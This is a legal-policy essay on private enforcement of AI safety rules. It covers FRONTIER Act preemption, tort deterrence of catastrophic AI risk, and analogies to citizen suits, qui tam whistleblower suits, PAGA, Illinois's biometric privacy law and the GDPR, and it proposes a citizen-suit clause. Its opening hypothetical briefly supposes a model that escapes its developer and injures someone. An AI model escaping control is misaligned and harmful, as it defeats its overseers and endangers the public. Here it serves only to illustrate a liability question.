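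A model that a company never releases may also fall outside the directive. If a developer uses a model only in California and the model escapes and injures someone in Berlin, the developer can argue that it never placed the model on the market or put it into service in the EU. If a court agreed, the victim would have to sue for negligence under national law.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made such negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so that October.

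### Suing the regulator

A person who can't sue a developer might try to make the government sue instead. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, because the agency had never approved them for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review such a refusal, because an agency has to choose how to spend its limited staff and money. A plaintiff can overcome that presumption if Congress has clearly told the agency when to enforce the law.

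*United States v. Texas* (2023) added a second obstacle. Texas and Louisiana argued that federal law required the government to arrest more immigrants than it planned to. The Court held that the states lacked standing, because a plaintiff generally has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else. It said the result might be different if an agency completely abandoned its duties. Someone who wanted the US Attorney General to sue a developer under the FRONTIER Act would almost certainly lose under both decisions.

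A suit over a missed deadline is more likely to succeed. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Court explained that judges can order an agency to take a specific step the law requires. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write rules for licensing the organisations that assess the largest developers. If the rules were a year late, an organisation that wanted a licence could show that it was losing business because of the delay. A court could order the Under Secretary to issue the rules, but could not decide how strict they should be.

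People can also petition an agency for a new rule and challenge a refusal in court, as Massachusetts did over greenhouse gases, though courts defer heavily to the agency in these cases. The Under Secretary could only raise the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, so a petition to lower it would be pointless.

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave standing

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers. Ordinary negligence and product liability claims should therefore survive, as should California's case against OpenAI under its unfair competition and nuisance laws.

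| Lawsuit | Main remedy | Would it survive section 9? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition, borrowing SB 53 | Refund or injunction | Probably not |
| Unfair competition, for deceiving customers | Refund or injunction | Yes |
| Negligence or product liability | Damages | Yes, unless it conflicts with another part of the Act |
| A new state law on strict liability for AI | Damages | Probably |
| Suit against a federal agency | An order to take a required step | Yes, because section 9 limits only states |

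The customer in the chatbot example could no longer borrow SB 53 once its duties became unenforceable. She might borrow the FRONTIER Act instead, because it forbids knowingly false statements in transparency reports, and *Rose* let customers borrow a federal law that preserved state laws. The developer would object that this bypasses the Act's enforcement system, in which even a state's lawsuit pauses when the federal government brings its own. The objection is serious, and Congress should specify in the Act whether customers can borrow it.

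A state law like the Future of Life Institute's model bills targets AI developers, so the exception for general laws wouldn't protect it. It probably wouldn't need the exception, because it would require developers to pay for harm rather than to disclose, audit or report. A rule making developers liable for failing to warn the public about catastrophic risks would be more vulnerable, because a warning is a disclosure.

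Federal law can sometimes block ordinary injury claims too. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim over a missing airbag because the claim conflicted with a federal plan to introduce airbags gradually, even though the statute preserved injury claims. If the Under Secretary's rules deliberately left developers a choice between two safety measures, a developer could argue that no jury may hold it liable for choosing one. By contrast, a Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would expressly let states give people greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

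### Can lawsuits prevent a catastrophe?

Most of these lawsuits compensate people after they have been hurt. Injunctions are the main exception, but a private plaintiff can seldom get one against a danger that everyone shares. In California, for example, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to her.

The usual reply is that the prospect of paying damages makes companies more careful. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, its developer faces an expected cost of $1 million a year and should be willing to spend up to that amount each year to remove the danger. The developer can act on the results of its own tests, without waiting for a regulator to discover the problem. The argument is a good one when the developer could afford to pay for the accident and a court could trace the accident to its model.

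Deterrence weakens as the possible harm grows beyond what the developer can pay, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose the same 1-in-1,000 danger would cause $1 trillion of damage, and the developer is worth $50 billion. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million, a twentieth as much, and no one could sue it if the catastrophe killed everyone.

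In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when a model causes an accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. Developers would then pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe left them unable to pay or the courts unable to function.

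The proposal would require changes to state law, because most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The US Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Punitive damages for a $10 million accident would therefore normally stay below $100 million, far less than the $950 million a year of expected harm that the developer in the example doesn't pay for. Weil's supporters can cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which several justices compared the punishment with the harm the defendant might have caused. But a jury would then have to estimate how close the accident came to a catastrophe, which a plaintiff would find as hard to prove as standing.

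## Private enforcement in environmental, fraud and privacy law

American environmental, fraud and privacy laws give private people very different roles in enforcement. The federal health privacy law only lets patients complain to the government. The Clean Water Act lets private citizens sue polluters, but any penalty goes to the US Treasury. A successful whistleblower under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, keeps up to 30 percent of the money recovered, and a plaintiff under Illinois's biometric privacy law can keep the whole award.

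### Food, medicines and health records

The AI safety laws are most like the American laws on food, medicines and health records, which leave enforcement to public authorities. Under the U.S. Code, proceedings to enforce the federal food and drug statute must be "by and in the name of the United States". A state may sue over some food standards and labels after giving 30 days' notice, but not if the federal government is already pursuing the case in court or has settled it. The FRONTIER Act would give states a similar secondary role.

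Someone injured by a drug can still sue under state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court let a musician who had lost her forearm after an injection sue over the drug's warning label. But in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), it blocked claims that a consultant had lied to the FDA to get bone screws onto the market, because the FDA itself polices fraud against the agency. If the FRONTIER Act passed, a developer that hid test results from the regulator could argue that people it harmed may sue over their injuries but not over the hidden results.

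Competitors may also be able to sue under federal false advertising law. Coca-Cola sold a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained 0.3 percent pomegranate juice. Only public authorities can enforce the food statute's labelling rules, but in *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the Supreme Court let a rival juice company sue under the false advertising law. An AI company that lost customers because a rival advertised false safety results could try a similar claim.

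The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals and insurers may do with patients' records. Margaret Acara sued a doctor for revealing her medical information in a deposition. In *Acara v. Banks* (2006), the Fifth Circuit held that she had no right to sue under HIPAA, because Congress had regulated the people who hold records and given enforcement to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. State attorneys general can also enforce HIPAA, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

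Courts disagree about whether patients can sue under state law over HIPAA violations. The highest courts of Connecticut and West Virginia let them use a HIPAA violation as evidence of negligence, according to Carlton Fields' *State Law Claims Based on HIPAA Guideline Violations Are Not Preempted*. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out negligence and other state claims over fees for copies of records. It called state common law "no substitute for the private right of action that Congress refused to create", according to Thomson Reuters' *Sixth Circuit Rules That Individuals Cannot Enforce HIPAA Access Rights*. New York courts could face the same question over the RAISE Act, which rules out a private right of action but doesn't mention using a violation as evidence.

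HIPAA also shows how little a public enforcer might do. The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces it, received 30,256 complaints in 2024, according to the office's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*. The office issued no subpoenas and completed 1,370 complaint investigations, only nine of which ended in a payment. Another 13 payments came from reviews the office started itself, for a total of $9.9 million.

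Many complaints concerned organisations or conduct that HIPAA doesn't cover, and about half of the completed investigations found too little evidence of a violation, so these figures don't prove that the office ignored serious violations. Better evidence of under-enforcement is that the office started no audits in 2024 because it lacked the money, although the law requires periodic ones. The office also announced no settlements for six months after announcing 16 between January and August 2025, according to McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions*.

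### Citizen suits under the Clean Water Act

Suppose a factory's own reports show that it puts more zinc into a river than its permit allows, and a local fishing club wants to sue. The U.S. Code's *Citizen suits* section sets out the procedure:

1. The club needs an interest that the pollution harms or may harm. Members who fish in the river have one.
2. The club notifies the factory, the state and the EPA, then waits 60 days.
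3. If the EPA or the state has already taken the factory to court and is diligently pursuing the case, the club can't bring its own. It may join the government's case if that case is in federal court.
4. Otherwise the club can ask a federal court to stop the pollution and impose civil penalties, which go to the Treasury.
5. If the club and the factory agree on a settlement for the court to approve, the Attorney General and the EPA get 45 days to review it first.
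6. If the club wins, the court may order the factory to pay for its lawyers and experts.

Citizens can't sue under the Clean Water Act if the violations are entirely in the past. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd. v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation, Inc.* (1987), a meat company had repeatedly broken its permit between 1981 and 1984. It installed new equipment, and its last reported violation was in May 1984, a month before environmental groups sued. The Court held that the Act covers only polluters who are alleged "to be in violation", so the violation must be continuing or likely to recur. The Court reasoned that giving a polluter 60 days to comply would be pointless if citizens could sue over old violations.

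A plaintiff doesn't have to prove at the start that the violations are continuing. She only has to allege it in good faith, which an appeals court later found the groups in *Gwaltney* had done, according to the legal publisher ELR's *Chesapeake Bay Found. v. Gwaltney of Smithfield, Ltd* (1988).

The same rule would defeat most lawsuits over a late AI safety report, because the violation usually ends when the developer publishes. Ginsburg (1998), in *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, read the law on reporting hazardous chemicals the same way, and would have dismissed that case without deciding whether the Constitution allowed it. Congress can word a law differently, as it did in 1990 when it changed the Clean Air Act to allow citizen suits over past violations if there is evidence that the polluter repeated them. But a plaintiff in federal court would still need standing.

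Citizen suits over water pollution are popular partly because violations are easy to prove. *Citizen Suits and the Clean Water Act* (Wagstaff 1988) points out that factories have to measure and report what they discharge, so a plaintiff can often find enough evidence in public records to win without a trial. AI developers don't publish anything as useful. A plaintiff can read a developer's safety framework but can't see how often the developer departed from it.

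Critics think advocacy groups overuse these suits. Beveridge & Diamond (2018), an environmental law firm, argued that citizen suits had strayed from their purpose of helping the government, and cited a 2006 estimate that someone receives a notice of intent to sue every day. That rate alone doesn't show over-enforcement, because it amounts to about 365 notices a year in a country with tens of thousands of permit holders, and many notices presumably never lead to a lawsuit. A better test would be how many of the alleged violations were real.

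### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act of 1863 lets a private person sue in the federal government's name when a company has defrauded it. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* suit. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

Suppose a nurse discovers that her hospital bills Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, for operations it never performed. Under the U.S. Code, she can sue the hospital by filing a complaint and giving the government her evidence. The court keeps the case secret for at least 60 days, and often longer, while the government investigates. The government can then take over the case or let her continue alone. If the case succeeds, she usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the government took over and 25 to 30 percent if it didn't, and the hospital also pays her reasonable legal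 costs.

Several rules discourage people from suing just for the reward. Once someone has filed a case, no other private person can bring one based on the same facts. A court will normally dismiss a case that repeats allegations from the news or a federal report, unless the plaintiff was an original source of the information. A plaintiff who continues without the government and loses may have to pay the defendant's legal costs if the claim was clearly frivolous.

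The nurse hasn't lost any money herself, so why does she have standing? The U.S. Supreme Court's *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000) gives the answer. Jonathan Stevens accused his former employer, a state agency, of overstating how much time its staff had spent on federally funded projects. The Court held that the prospect of a reward wasn't enough for standing, since someone who had bet on the case would also gain from it. But people can transfer legal claims to each other, and the new owner of a claim can sue over the original owner's injury. The Act in effect transfers part of the government's claim to the whistleblower. (Stevens lost anyway, because the Court decided that the Act doesn't let private people sue a state.)

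The Court also relied on history. English informers could sue for part of a penalty by the 14th century, and the first US Congress passed several similar laws. Informers often abused these laws by suing people under obsolete statutes, and England repealed the last of its own in 1951.

*Vermont Agency* did not decide whether such suits take too much power from the President. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer in 2019, alleging that it gave Medicare false diagnoses. A trial judge dismissed her case in 2024, ruling that a whistleblower who sues for the government is a federal officer, whom the President must appoint. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court disagreed on 1 September 2026 in *United States of America v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026). An officer holds a continuing position, whereas a whistleblower's role lasts for one case, pays at most once, and doesn't pass to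 a new whistleblower if the first one leaves.

The appeals court sent two other arguments back to the lower court, that only the President may exercise executive power and that he has too little control over whistleblowers. Similar challenges are pending in two more appeals courts, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions*. Three Supreme Court justices have called such arguments substantial, but the Court declined in May 2026 to hear a case about them.

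Whistleblowers bring in most of the money under the False Claims Act. Settlements and judgments reached a record $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, of which more than $5.3 billion came from whistleblowers' suits, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits, also a record, while the government opened 401 investigations.

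One large case in these figures makes whistleblowers seem more successful on their own. Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *DOJ False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in FY 2025* reports that 43 percent of the whistleblower money came from cases the government had not joined. That money includes a $1.6 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen, which is under appeal and which the government hasn't collected, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. The government had not joined that case, and without it the share falls to about 18 percent.

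The False Claims Act may already cover some AI safety promises. The Justice Department uses it against contractors that knowingly break cybersecurity requirements. If a developer sold a model to a federal agency and falsely promised to protect the weights from theft, an employee who knew the promise was false could sue. She would have to show that the promise mattered to the agency's decision to pay. The Act wouldn't cover a false public report about a model the government never bought.

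### California's Private Attorneys General Act

California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) of 2004 lets employees sue for penalties that the state could collect for labour law violations, such as missed breaks. An employee notifies the state's labour agency and can sue if the agency doesn't take up the case within 65 days.

Employers complained that one employee could sue over violations that had affected only her colleagues. Business groups proposed a ballot measure to repeal the Act, then withdrew it in 2024 in return for a reform. An employee can now normally sue only over the kinds of violation she has suffered herself. The reform raised the employees' share of the penalties from 25 to 35 percent, and the state keeps the rest. For employers that take all reasonable steps to comply, it also capped penalties at 15 percent of the normal amount if they did so before the employee's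 notice, or 30 percent if they do so within 60 days after it.

For example, an employer with 200 workers that broke a rule in each of 26 pay periods could owe $520,000 at the standard rate of $100 per worker per period. The cap would reduce this to $78,000 if the employer had already audited its payroll, trained its managers and corrected problems. A similar discount in an AI law would give developers a reason to check their own reports before anyone complained.

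PAGA fits the theory in *Vermont Agency* less well. In *Magadia v. Wal-Mart* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that an employee couldn't sue in federal court over meal-break violations that had not affected him. The court declined to treat PAGA like the False Claims Act, which lets the government take over a whistleblower's case later or end it, because California had kept too little control over its claim. An AI law that relied on this theory should therefore give the government real control over each case.

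### Fingerprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can claim, without proving a loss, $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally.

An amusement park took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for his season pass without the required consent. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that his mother could sue on his behalf without showing any further harm. A plaintiff with such a claim might lack standing in federal court after *TransUnion*, but Illinois courts can hear the case.

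White Castle, a fast-food chain, had its workers scan their fingerprints to see their pay slips. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court greatly increased the potential damages by holding, by four votes to three, that every scan without consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that as many as 9,500 workers could claim more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each. The majority replied that judges could award less and suggested that the legislature reconsider the law.

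The legislature did so in August 2024. A person can now recover only once if a company repeatedly collects the same fingerprint by the same method. For 9,500 workers, that limits damages for collection to $47.5 million even at the higher rate, though a company that shared the fingerprints could owe more. The FRONTIER Act raises the same problem by counting violations daily.

### Privacy claims in Europe

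Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people claim compensation when a violation causes them financial loss or other harm, such as distress, but it doesn't fix an amount. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Austrian postal service had guessed people's political views from statistics, and a man it had linked to a party he disliked claimed €1,000 for his distress. The EU's Court of Justice held that a person must have suffered harm to get compensation, but that the harm doesn't have to be serious.

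Later that year, in a case about hackers who stole data from the Bulgarian tax authority, the Court held that a well-founded fear of future misuse can count as harm. This rule is more generous to claimants than American federal law, but a claimant must still fear misuse of her own data, which someone who fears an AI catastrophe generally can't claim.

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a non-profit organisation act for people who ask it to. Member states may also let organisations bring cases without being asked, but not for compensation. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (2022), the Court of Justice held that a German consumer group could sue in this way without naming a particular victim. This arrangement would suit AI safety reports because an organisation can seek an order to comply, but nobody makes money by finding minor violations.

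### Too much enforcement or too little?

| Law | Who can bring a case | Who receives the money | What a private plaintiff must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drug statute, HIPAA | Public authorities | Mainly the government | No private suit |
| Clean Water Act | People whose interests the pollution may harm | US Treasury | Harm and a continuing violation |
| False Claims Act | The government, or a private person in its name | Government, with 15 to 30 percent usually for the whistleblower | Fraud against the government |
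| PAGA | Employees who suffered the violation | 65 percent to the state, 35 percent to employees | A violation that affected them |
| Illinois biometric law | People whose data a company misused | The plaintiffs | A violation of their own rights |
| GDPR, Article 82 | People harmed by a violation | The claimants | Financial or other harm |

The clearest case of over-enforcement comes from patent law. Until 2011, anyone could sue a company for deceptively marking a product with a patent that didn't cover it, and keep half of the fine. In late 2009 an appeals court ruled that the fine of up to $500 applied to each item. Hundreds of lawsuits followed, many over expired patents on ordinary goods, and Congress abolished the reward two years later. Most of the plaintiffs had suffered no harm and were looking for errors in public statements. This is a worrying precedent for AI safety reports, which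 people could search for errors in the same way.

Texas has had a biometric privacy law much like Illinois's since 2009, but only the Texas Attorney General can enforce it. Private plaintiffs in Illinois sued Facebook in 2015 and settled for $650 million. Texas filed its first case under its law in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, and settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. The public case recovered more, but the private one came seven years earlier and may have shown Texas that such a case could succeed.

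Rewarding people who sue over violations that anyone can spot tends to attract too many lawsuits, especially if the penalty grows with each item or scan. Rewards work better when the plaintiff brings evidence that the government doesn't have.

### A citizen-suit clause for AI safety reports

A clause for AI could therefore treat missing reports differently from false ones. Suppose Congress added these rules to the FRONTIER Act:

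1. If a developer hasn't published a required report, a customer or a professional evaluator of AI models may ask a federal court to order publication. She must first give the developer and the US Attorney General 60 days' notice, and she can't sue if the government is already pursuing the violation in court.
2. She can recover her legal costs but gets no share of any penalty.
3. A person with inside knowledge that a developer knowingly published a false report may sue on the government's behalf. She files in secret, and the government has 60 days to take over the case, end it or let her continue. If the case succeeds, she receives 15 to 30 percent of the penalty.
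4. Each false report counts as one violation, however long it stays online.
5. The court keeps dangerous technical details secret even after the rest of the case becomes public.

The second rule exists because the bill's penalties accrue daily. The maximum penalty for a report 30 days late is $30 million, so without the rule, a person who noticed that a web page was missing could receive a 30 percent share, or $9 million.

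Secrecy is a problem even when a developer publishes no report at all. Anyone can see that the report is missing, but the plaintiff must also show that the developer was required to publish one, which depends on how much computing power it used. The clause could require the developer to give the court this figure confidentially once the plaintiff produced a credible outside estimate above the threshold. Developers whose models have no such estimate would still escape these lawsuits.

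For false reports, the employee supplies the secret evidence, and the government sees it before the public does. The government's power to end the case also protects national security. The Eleventh Circuit noted that in all but the most exceptional circumstances, courts must let the government dismiss a False Claims Act case it has joined. But an administration friendly to a developer could use this power to end a good case, so the clause should require it to give Congress its reasons.

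A judge wouldn't need to understand much about AI to settle a dispute about facts. For example, a developer might report that it had tested a model's hacking ability when the employee's records showed that nobody had run the test. It would be much harder to decide whether the developer lied by writing that the model gave "no meaningful help" with a weapon, because experts could disagree about what help is meaningful. Developers would therefore have a reason to prefer vague conclusions. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring reports to name each test and give its result.

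An evaluator who needs a developer's missing report for her work probably has standing under *Akins*. If the developer published the report during the notice period, she would have the information she needed and would no longer have a case.

Standing is less certain for the employee. The False Claims Act usually concerns money that the government has lost, whereas a false AI safety report may cost the government nothing. In *Vermont Agency*, the Supreme Court recognised that breaking a federal law also injures the government's sovereignty, but it described the Act as transferring a claim for damages. The best precedent for the employee is *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), in which a man sued over expired patent numbers on bow ties. The Federal Circuit held that breaking the law had injured the United States and that Congress had transferred the right to sue over that injury. The employee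 would therefore probably have standing, but the Supreme Court might disagree or decide that all such suits take too much power from the President.

A state could avoid both federal problems by writing a similar clause into its own law and having its own courts hear the cases. But a state's penalties might be too small to attract whistleblowers. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so a 25 percent share would be at most $250,000, which may not compensate someone for ending her career at a leading AI company.

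Neither part of the clause would have settled the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI, because OpenAI had published its framework and the Midas Project had no inside knowledge. Congress could also let outsiders ask a court whether a developer had followed its framework, but only after the Under Secretary had set minimum requirements. Otherwise, developers could avoid such challenges by promising less.
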